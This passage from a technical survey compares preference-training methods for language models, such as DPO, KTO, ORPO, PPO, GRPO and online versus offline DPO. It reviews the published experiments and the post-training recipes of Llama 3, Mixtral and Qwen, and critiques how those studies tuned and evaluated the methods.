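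Lahlou and colleagues tried ORPO with learning rates of $10^{-8}$, $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, none of them close to the roughly $5\times10^{-7}$ at which Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best ORPO results after SFT. The best run had the lowest learning rate and the lowest weight on the preference term. A learning rate of $10^{-8}$ hardly changes the model, and the run's score matches the SFT score to within rounding, so the study doesn't show what ORPO can do on this data. Lahlou and colleagues also chose all these settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which favors the method with the most thorough search, in this case DPO.

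To support their result, Lahlou and colleagues cite *Insights into Alignment*, a 2024 benchmark by Amir Saeidi, Shivanshu Verma and Chitta Baral, which they read as showing that DPO outperforms its variants on various tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that this benchmark held $\beta$ fixed, used models of a single size and left out ORPO.

The opposite result comes from Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained small versions of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the data, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote eight solutions to each training problem from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gave some 63,000 preference pairs. They then tested every model five times with different random seeds, and the average accuracies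 in percent were:

| Test | DPO, 1.7 billion | KTO, 1.7 billion | DPO, 4 billion | KTO, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 79.4 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| MATH | 48.9 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 66.7 |
| MATH500 | 49.4 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| AMC23 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 43.5 |
| Minerva | 15.1 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 26.8 |

KTO is ahead in all ten comparisons. The confidence intervals don't overlap on GSM8K, MATH and MATH500, but they do on Minerva and on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. MATH500 is a subset of MATH, so those two rows are not independent evidence. The five seeds vary only how a finished model samples its answers, and each row describes one training run per method, so it is unknown how much the results would change with a second run.

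The scores do appear to vary. Kim and colleagues report DPO's accuracy twice for the same models, in the main comparison and in a later experiment on extra data. The two figures are 77.3% and 72.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and 56.7% and 63.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH. Using the higher MATH figure would cut KTO's lead on that test from about 11 points to under 4. The ranking also depends on how the model generates its answers. On GSM8K, IPO beats DPO by one point when the 4-billion-parameter model always picks the most likely next token, but trails it by ten when the model samples at random.

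### Why the two mathematics studies disagree

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer in size to the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2, and KTO beat DPO there too, scoring 61.6% on GSM8K against 44.5%.

Label noise doesn't explain the conflicting results either. The KTO paper's expectation that DPO does better on clean pairs fits the 2024 result, because the digit-swapped steps are about as clean as pairs can be. But KTO did better than DPO on Kim and colleagues' data, where the labels are also fairly clean because a program checked the final answers.

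The more plausible cause is whether SFT came before preference training. Lahlou and colleagues first ran SFT on the correct steps, as the DPO paper recommends. Kim and colleagues used the base model as the reference and describe no SFT stage. A base model gives low probability to another model's polished solutions. DPO trains the model only to raise the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one, while KTO rewards raising the probability of each correct solution itself, which is part of what SFT does. That would explain why DPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 61.2% to 56.7%, while KTO raised it to 67.4%. The KTO paper's own results without SFT also support this explanation.

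KTO's lead over DPO on GSM8K fell from 17 points to 7 when Kim and colleagues started from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to answer questions. KTO scored 84.6%, DPO 77.6% and the untouched Instruct model 82.0%. The starting model therefore matters a lot, but it doesn't explain the remaining 7 points. DPO also lowered the Instruct model's score by 4.4 points, which better settings might have prevented.

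In the same study's chat experiments, the choice of $\beta$ may have added to KTO's advantage. After training on about 16,000 pairs in the style of UltraFeedback, the 4-billion-parameter model won more than 50% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with KTO and 32.9% with DPO, after correction for length. KTO used $\beta = 0.01$ and DPO used $\beta = 0.1$, which kept the DPO model closer to the reference model. Meng and colleagues suggest that holding a policy close to a weak reference model may be counterproductive, and a base model that has never learned to chat is a very weak reference. The search also picked the highest learning rate tested for every method, so the best rate may have been higher still.

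### A gain from tuning alone

Kim and colleagues introduced their own method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), which adds a term to the DPO loss for how the model that wrote the data would have continued an answer. In the mathematics experiments, they searched for good settings only for RePO and its simplified version, and trained both at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. They trained DPO, IPO, KTO and the other baselines at $5\times10^{-7}$, ten times lower. They disclose this and say they kept the baselines uniform to isolate the effect of the loss function.

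With Qwen3 1.7B, RePO scored 80.5% on GSM8K and DPO scored 77.3%, but the two runs used different learning rates as well as different losses, so the 3.2-point gap could come from either. Using the same learning rate for both would not have isolated the effect of the loss, because different losses need different rates. Isolating it requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method and comparing the best results.

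Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much tuning $\beta$ alone can improve a method. They started with the preference part of ASFT at its best learning rate with $\beta = 1$, which is the published method, and then varied only $\beta$. Llama 3.1 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.3 points, and the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 points. For ORPO, the gains were 3.5 and 7.0 points respectively. The 8.3-point gain is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in any of Meng and colleagues' four setups, so a paper could have presented "ASFT with a temperature" as a new algorithm and reported a larger improvement than SimPO's by leaving the original ASFT at its default.

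### Starting model, task and scale

The ranking of the methods also depends on how much SFT the model has had. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations) and ran every method on each. With 5–10% of the data, all the methods reached at least 95% of the score they reached with all of it. Below that, DPO and IPO did best, which makes sense because both hold the model near a reference. At 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the eight methods in the main experiment. They kept the settings that were best with the full data, so tuning may again explain some of this reordering. A comparison that starts every method from a raw base model tends to favour ORPO and KTO, because their losses, unlike DPO's, directly train the model to produce the good answers.

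Chat scores also don't show changes in other abilities. When Meng and colleagues ran their models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, truthfulness scores improved, by more than 10 points in some cases, and general knowledge fell slightly. On GSM8K, a math test, almost every method except ORPO made the model worse in at least one of the four setups. Meng and colleagues think the SFT term in ORPO's loss protected it. Someone choosing a method for a general assistant might accept a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to preserve math ability.

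These studies can give a fair idea of how the losses rank on models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters trained on public preference data. Nearly all the chat results use UltraFeedback or its prompts, so the experiments on different models share much of their data. Outside mathematics, GPT models scored the outputs, except for the votes on Chatbot Arena. None of the four studies trained a model of 70 billion parameters or more, or used fresh human preferences of the kind a large lab can buy. If Gorbatovski and colleagues are right that the gap between losses depends on how a model's capacity compares with the difficulty of the task, a ranking at 8 billion parameters may not hold at 70 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their conclusions to fixed preference pairs and warn that they may not carry over to online DPO.

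## Experiments that compare offline training with online reinforcement learning

The experiments above trained every method on stored preference pairs. In other studies, the model wrote new answers during training, and those answers were scored. This usually worked better than offline DPO, but the gain varied widely. It was under one point on a broad set of benchmarks, while in competitive programming a capable model solved no problems after offline DPO. Later experiments suggest that the gain comes mainly from the new answers, because the DPO loss does about as well as reinforcement learning when it also trains on them.

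### PPO against DPO

In early 2024, DPO outperformed PPO in many academic comparisons, although OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with reinforcement learning. Xu, Fu and colleagues asked whether DPO was better or academic researchers had set PPO up badly in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024).

The first experiment was on dialogue and trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant answers. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and judged the rest ties. Another experiment used iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs, with each round starting from the model the last one produced. That narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

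The differences were larger on SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction data set. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to the model that SafeRLHF's creators released, so zero means equally helpful.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
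| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two safe or two unsafe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO did badly at first because the SafeRLHF answers were very different from what the starting model would write. Extra SFT on those answers helped, as did removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label. PPO needed neither step. Iterative DPO, which trains on newly generated answers, matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful.

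For code, Xu and colleagues used test cases instead of a reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and nothing for any other program. For iterative DPO, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and the same tests sorted them into chosen and rejected ones. If all five failed, a correct solution from the data set became the chosen answer. The table gives the share of problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

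| Model size and difficulty | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion, competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13 billion, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 13 billion, competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34 billion, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34 billion, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

On APPS, iterative DPO never beat the SFT model. PPO didn't either at 7 billion parameters, but at 34 billion it more than doubled the score on the hardest problems. On CodeContest, a harder set, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%, iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and offline DPO on the data set's own correct and incorrect programs lowered it to zero. The offline model had started to write meaningless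 fragments. Better settings might have prevented this collapse, so the zero is weak evidence of how good DPO could be at programming. The iterative DPO result on APPS is stronger evidence, since those runs did not collapse and had nearly perfect labels.

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's results depend heavily on how it is set up. With a batch size of 64, their first PPO version lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages (the gaps between actual and expected reward) within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A comparison using only the first version would have made DPO look far better than PPO.

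### A lead of under one point on general benchmarks

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, tested general ability instead of single tasks. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 per data set, which PPO used to train its reward model. The scores below are averages over six areas (factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions), covered by 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

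| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (user votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (hired raters) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (ratings by a model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (ratings by GPT-4) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scores higher than DPO on all five data sets, by an average of 0.7 points, and Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. But when they repeated the UltraFeedback run with the same PPO settings, the score fell from 62.2 to 61.7, so chance alone can change a score by 0.5 points, which is most of the average lead.

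Averaged across the data sets, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Almost all of the safety difference comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where both models learned to give more toxic answers. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four data sets, the two methods were within a point of each other on safety, so this is weak evidence that PPO makes models safer. Most of the reasoning difference similarly comes from one data set, Nectar.

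The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 data sets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. They write that DPO did better on Llama 3, but their scores contradict this. Another PPO run, with extra mathematics and coding prompts, scored 58.9.

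PPO can also gain from training on unlabelled prompts, which the table doesn't show. Ivison and colleagues raised the 13-billion model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62% by training it with the 70-billion reward model on the questions from the GSM8K training set, without their solutions. With the 13-billion reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, targeted prompts gave worse results than ordinary ones, probably because that reward model judged unfamiliar questions badly.

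### Five explanations for the gap

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, the source of the answers and the use of a reward model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for every run and varied only the source of the answers.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to simulate human preferences and label the answer pairs in four public data sets. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. Online runs first trained a preference model of the same size as the policy on the same pairs, then used it to rank two new answers from the current policy at each step. Online training therefore received no extra information about the simulated human preferences. The 11-billion-parameter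 model then judged answers from policies that had the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

The best online policies beat the best offline ones on all four data sets. The gap was wide on summarisation and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and smaller on Chatbot Arena and on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Online policies did better even though they used one setting throughout, while the offline runs covered several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

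| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Slightly better than the SFT model |
| An offline policy is worse than a preference model at telling which answer wins | Compare each offline policy's accuracy with its win rate | Almost no relation |
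| Losses that compare two answers cause the problem | Run SFT on the better answer of each pair instead | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrinks slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Saving the pairs from an online run and training on them in their original order produces the same policy, apart from tiny numerical differences, because every update is the same. Shuffling the same pairs removes most of the advantage of online training, because the answers no longer match the policy at the time it learns from them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers can be slightly out of date.

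The derivations of DPO and IPO predict a policy at least somewhat better than the one that wrote the data. In the second test, however, training on answers from the strong online policy produced a policy far weaker than that one. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because real data never has the full coverage it assumes.

Offline policies learned to rank the stored pairs with 60–70% accuracy. Online policies stayed below 50% on those pairs but wrote better answers. The chosen answers in the data set lost probability in every run, and lost the most in the offline runs. This matters less for an online policy, which is shifting probability to newer answers that the preference model scores higher.

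These results don't completely rule out data coverage as an explanation for the gap between offline and online training. With larger policies, offline training on the shuffled online data came closer to online training on two of three tasks, and with the SFT loss it matched online training. The policies were also small T5 models, and Tang and colleagues tested them on prompts from the training set.

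### How online DPO works

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study from Meta, ran online DPO as follows:

1. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. Two are enough in principle.
2. A judge scores them. For chat prompts, this was a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution.
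3. The scores determine the pair. In chat, the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. In mathematics, the program picks one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and skips the prompt if all the answers are correct or all are wrong.
4. The DPO loss on these pairs updates the policy.
5. After $s$ updates, the generator receives the policy's new parameters, and the process continues with new answers.

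Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and semi-online at larger finite values. If the generator never receives new parameters, training is ordinary offline DPO on answers that the starting model wrote. Changing $s$ therefore isolates the effect of fresh data. To isolate the effect of the loss, Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO, another online method.

The two losses are closer than they look. Suppose a developer also resets the reference model to the current policy before every update. Both log-ratios are then zero, the gap $g$ is zero, and DPO moves the parameters in the direction

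$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from the reward of each one. With one correct answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0), the average is 1/2, so the two answers get weights of +1/2 and −1/2. Apart from GRPO's penalty for drift, this is the same update that online DPO makes when its reference model matches the current model, without the factor $\beta$. The methods differ in practice because GRPO uses larger groups and some online DPO runs keep the reference model fixed.

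Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate models for math and chat. Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of math problems, scored by the percentage answered correctly. The chat columns show scores with GPT-4o as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
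| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On Math500, online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, scored five points higher than offline DPO. Online DPO and GRPO were less than one point apart, well within the error margin. Updating the model that generates answers only once every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as fully online training. In mathematics, then, offline DPO trailed reinforcement learning because it trained on stale answers, and changing the loss made no measurable difference.

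The chat results also favor online training, but the gains are suspiciously large. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of GPT-4o, online DPO won 83.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, up from 53.2% for offline DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model is not that much better than GPT-4 Turbo. Training used only 1,000 prompts, the answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher, and the same model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. A run that mixed mathematics and chat prompts avoided this drop, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

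Several fixes designed for DPO were unnecessary in these mathematics runs. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers did not help, because those answers lost little probability without it. Using every correct–incorrect pair instead of one random pair made no difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. These results are the best evidence that fresh data provides some of the same benefits as the DPO variants, although the study used only one starting model.

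Online DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, a problem Lanchantin and colleagues reduced by raising a small constant in the optimizer. On math problems, answers could shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed fixed. The policy's word choice also became much less varied, and a loss term meant to preserve variety did not reliably help.

Online DPO has nevertheless reached commercial practice, since the French company Mistral used it for its Ministral 3 models.

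### Which stored pairs teach the most

If the match between the answers and the policy matters, a developer who must train offline can choose pairs that suit the starting model. Tang and colleagues tested this with pairs from different stages of an online run. Offline training worked better when one answer came from the SFT model and the other from an early online policy than when both came from later policies. It was hard to improve on the original data, probably because the SFT model had learned to imitate those answers. A large quality difference between the two answers did not help by itself.

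Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), a group that included several of DPO's inventors, tried to determine when sampling new answers from the model during training is worth the extra effort. Their paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated two factors that earlier comparisons had mixed together, on-policy sampling and a "negative gradient", which means that the loss actively lowers the probability of some answers. PPO has both, offline DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on the preferred answers has neither.

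"Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data" reports that, in toy problems and in experiments with language models, training on the model's own answers and pushing down the probability of bad answers each helped, and that combining them helped more. The size of the gain depended on how likely the best answers were under the starting model. If that model already gives good answers a high probability, SFT on the preferred ones can be enough. If the best answers are unlikely, SFT moves probability to them too slowly because it tries to cover all the good answers in the data, whereas reinforcement learning and some versions of DPO can concentrate on a few of the best. The paper recommends collecting the model's own imperfect answers, including bad ones to push down, instead of buying only excellent answers from elsewhere.

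*Unpacking DPO and PPO* includes a small test of whether DPO needs excellent answers. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs from each group. The trained models' average scores were 57.3 for the strongest group, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. The researchers conclude that ranking the answers correctly matters more than their absolute quality.

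*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) builds a training recipe on this idea. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B was trained with DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a model less than half its size. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose chosen answers came from much stronger models. When the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at GSM8K than the Tülu SFT model.

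A model can't learn much from SFT on a weaker model's answers, because SFT trains it to copy them. It can still learn from pairs of these answers through DPO, because a pair can show it how to improve even if neither answer is good. The 0.4-point difference is best read as a tie, but a tie is valuable because the weak answers cost much less to produce. The Allen Institute for AI later used this kind of data for its Olmo 3 models.

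This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Tang and colleagues that a difference in quality is not enough. Their failed pairs came from policies that had moved far from the SFT model, whereas ordinary chat answers from small models may still look plausible to an SFT model of 8 billion parameters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also compares two offline data sets. It shows that strong answers are often a waste of money in offline DPO, but it does not test how much answers sampled from the model during training would have added.

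### Cost, quality and scale

Online training takes much more computation. On UltraFeedback, PPO for the 13-billion-parameter Tülu model took Ivison and colleagues three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours for the reward model. DPO took nine hours. Generating answers took more than 95% of the PPO time. Using larger batches for this step cut one run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, practically the same as DPO's 61.0. For a general assistant of that size, PPO's extra computation raised the average score by about one point over DPO when everything went well.

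Semi-online DPO is a compromise between offline and online training that is more efficient than fully online training. If the generator gets new parameters only every 10 or 100 steps, it can generate the answers for all those steps in parallel while the policy trains. DPO also needs only two answers per prompt in the training step, so it uses less memory than GRPO. In mathematics, semi-online DPO showed no measurable loss in performance, but in chat, updating the generator only every 100 steps made training too unstable.

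It is unclear whether these results hold for the much larger models of leading labs, because the studies found opposite trends as models grew. In the DeepMind experiments, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while on APPS the advantage of PPO over iterative DPO grew from 13 to 34 billion. The source of the reward may explain the difference. The DeepMind policies learned from a small preference model, which limits how far a bigger policy can improve, whereas the test cases used on APPS stay accurate however good the policy gets. If so, online training should help most for large models on tasks with checkable answers, which the labs' later move to reinforcement learning with such rewards also suggests.

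The studies also leave out things a leading lab would do. All of them kept the human labels fixed. Ivison and colleagues suggest new rounds of annotation, which would keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, but did not test them. None of the studies trained an agent that uses tools over many steps. Lanchantin and colleagues expect semi-online training to suit such agents, since the policy could keep learning while long tasks finish, but they tested only single answers. Fresh answers beat stale ones on models from 770 million to 34 billion parameters and with several losses, so the direction of the results probably carries over to larger runs, but the size of the gap does not, because it already varies from under one point to more than twenty across the academic experiments.

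## Llama 3 and other models of 2024 trained with DPO

Several developers publicly described their post-training in 2024, and most used DPO. The earliest, such as Mistral, seem to have made a single pass over stored preference pairs. Later in the year, Meta ran six rounds of DPO with new human comparisons each time, Alibaba ran it online, and Nvidia changed the loss to follow a reward model's scores. Apple developed its own online reinforcement learning algorithm and used DPO only in a supporting role.

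### Llama 3's six rounds

Llama 3 is a family of open models whose largest member has 405 billion parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a cycle that it ran six times:

1. Annotators chat with the models. At each turn they compare two answers from two different models and mark how much better the winner is on a four-level scale. They can also edit the winning answer to improve it further.
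2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons it has collected so far.
3. The best current model writes between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best one. This is called rejection sampling.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on the selected answers, mixed with synthetic data and a small amount of human-written data.
5. DPO trains the resulting model on the most recent comparisons only.
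6. The new models write the answers that annotators compare in the next round.

DPO was attractive partly because it needs no reward model, but Meta trained one anyway and used it to choose SFT examples and filter data. Meta kept an example as high quality if its reward was in the top quarter or if an earlier Llama 3 model gave it full marks. The two ratings often disagreed.

Meta trained with DPO only on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better", and discarded near-ties. About 82% of the comparisons came from general English conversation, 7% from coding, 5% from languages other than English, and 6% from reasoning and tool use. Meta also used programs to check mathematics and code, but mainly to select SFT examples. These checks mattered for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, because training it on its own unchecked coding answers didn't help and sometimes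 made it worse.

### Masked tokens and an SFT term

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first was to leave out the formatting tokens, the special markers that open a message or end a turn, in both the chosen and rejected answers. Both answers contain the same markers, so standard DPO trains the model to make them more likely in the chosen answer and less likely in the rejected one. Meta saw models that repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause.

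The second change adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Meta gives two reasons for this term: it keeps the model's formatting intact, and it prevents likelihood displacement. Plain DPO gave the worked pair the same loss with or without displacement. If the new term uses the average log-probability per token, the loss is 0.90 without displacement and 0.96 with it, so training now favours keeping the chosen answer likely. But 0.96 is still below the starting value of 1.09, so displacement would still reduce the loss. If the term uses the total log-probability, the loss rises from 8.7 at the start to 9.5 with displacement, so training strongly discourages it. How well $\alpha = 0.2$ works therefore depends on whether the implementation uses the average or the total.

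For the SFT term, Meta credits Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and a paper by Pal and colleagues, both from 2024, though SLiC-HF already had an SFT term in May 2023. The combined loss also spread to smaller developers. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO plus an SFT term to grade other models' answers. The developers tried $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ and chose 1, five times Meta's value.

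In Razin and colleagues' experiments, adding the term stopped the fall in refusals that plain DPO had caused. It made no difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs in mathematics. Llama 3's training was somewhere between those two settings, and Meta published no comparison with and without the term.

### Why Meta preferred DPO to PPO

Meta also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO. It reports, without giving figures, that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests like IFEval. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words".

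The claim that DPO took less compute than PPO is plausible. If the reward and value models had been as large as the policy, PPO would have needed to hold 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, while DPO with stored reference log-probabilities would have needed 405 billion.

The quality claim is harder to assess because Meta does not describe how it set up PPO, and Xu and colleagues found that a weak PPO setup could more than halve a model's score on programming problems. The claim is good evidence that DPO was the better choice for Meta's engineers in 2024, with the time and hardware they had, but much weaker evidence that DPO is the better algorithm.

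Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.1, the default in the original paper, but a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, about twenty times the rate that had worked for smaller open models. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because batch size and the number of steps also affect how much training changes a model. Meta says DPO took fewer steps than SFT, which ran for 8,500 to 9,000.

### Fresh pairs with an offline loss

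Llama 3's DPO stage was offline within each round, but between rounds the stronger models wrote new answers and people judged them. Meta used only the latest comparisons for DPO, because their answers more closely resembled the current policy's own output, but trained the reward model on all of them.

The procedure resembles Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online DPO, but Meta's generator changed only between rounds, and people rather than a reward model judged the pairs. Each pair also matched the policy less closely because its two answers came from different models, sometimes trained with different data and recipes. At least one answer therefore came from a model other than the one later trained on the pair.

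SFT made up for some of this. Each round's SFT data contained answers that the latest models had written and the reward model had selected, so before DPO began, the SFT model had already learned to write like the models that wrote the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended SFT on the chosen answers for a similar reason. Repeating the cycle took a lot of human work, since Meta used millions of human instructions and preference judgements overall, but it gave Llama 3 some of the benefits of online training without an online reinforcement learning system.

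### From Mixtral to Qwen2.5

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes the post-training of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in one sentence. Mistral ran SFT on an instruction data set and then DPO on a paired feedback data set. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8.32 and well above Llama 2 70B Chat's 6.86. In December 2023 it was the highest-ranked open model on Chatbot Arena, with 1121 points. Claude 2.1 had 1117, which made the two practically tied, since a four-point lead corresponds to winning about 50.6% of votes. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used SFT followed by DPO for DeepSeek LLM, according to its January 2024 report.

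By July 2024, Alibaba was using both offline and online DPO. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes SFT on more than 500,000 examples, followed by DPO on a stored set of preference pairs, and then online DPO in which a reward model judged the responses.

Some of the stored pairs came from annotators, who ranked answers by Qwen models of different sizes. For mathematics, the team paired solutions that reached the correct result with solutions that did not, and for code it ran the programs against test cases. For instructions such as a length limit, a model wrote a small program to check whether an answer obeyed them.

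To prevent preference training from damaging other abilities, the Qwen team changed the optimizer and kept the DPO loss. Its Online Merging Optimizer combines each update with the difference between the SFT model and the pretrained model, which steers training towards what the model learned in SFT. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), by Alibaba researchers, tests the optimizer with DPO, IPO and KTO. These are the IPO and KTO results for Qwen1.5 7B Chat after training on UltraFeedback. OnDARE and OnTIES are two versions of the new optimizer, and AdamW is the usual one.

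| Loss | Optimizer | Average benchmark score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | AdamW | 58.1 | 7.06 |
| IPO | OnDARE | 57.0 | 7.09 |
| IPO | OnTIES | 57.3 | 7.34 |
| KTO | AdamW | 58.3 | 7.18 |
| KTO | OnDARE | 58.6 | 7.46 |
| KTO | OnTIES | 59.3 | 7.42 |

With AdamW, KTO leads IPO by only 0.2 and 0.12 points. Changing the optimizer moved the MT-Bench scores by up to 0.28, but differences this small mean little. The table still shows that people at Alibaba had run both variants on a Qwen model. The Qwen2 report credits their optimizer but describes preference training only with DPO.

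In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024), the Qwen team calls DPO "offline reinforcement learning" and uses it for mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. The SFT model answered a new set of questions, and automatic checks sorted its answers into chosen (passed) and rejected (failed). After review by people and programs, about 150,000 pairs remained. The team trained on them for one pass at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$, again with the merging optimizer, and then ran a stage of online reinforcement learning with GRPO.

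The Qwen team says it used DPO here because reward models judge such answers poorly, whereas a developer can prepare reliable labels in advance. RLVR, a name the Allen Institute for AI introduced with Tülu 3 in November 2024, uses the same kinds of checks as a reward during training.

### Nvidia's reward-aware loss

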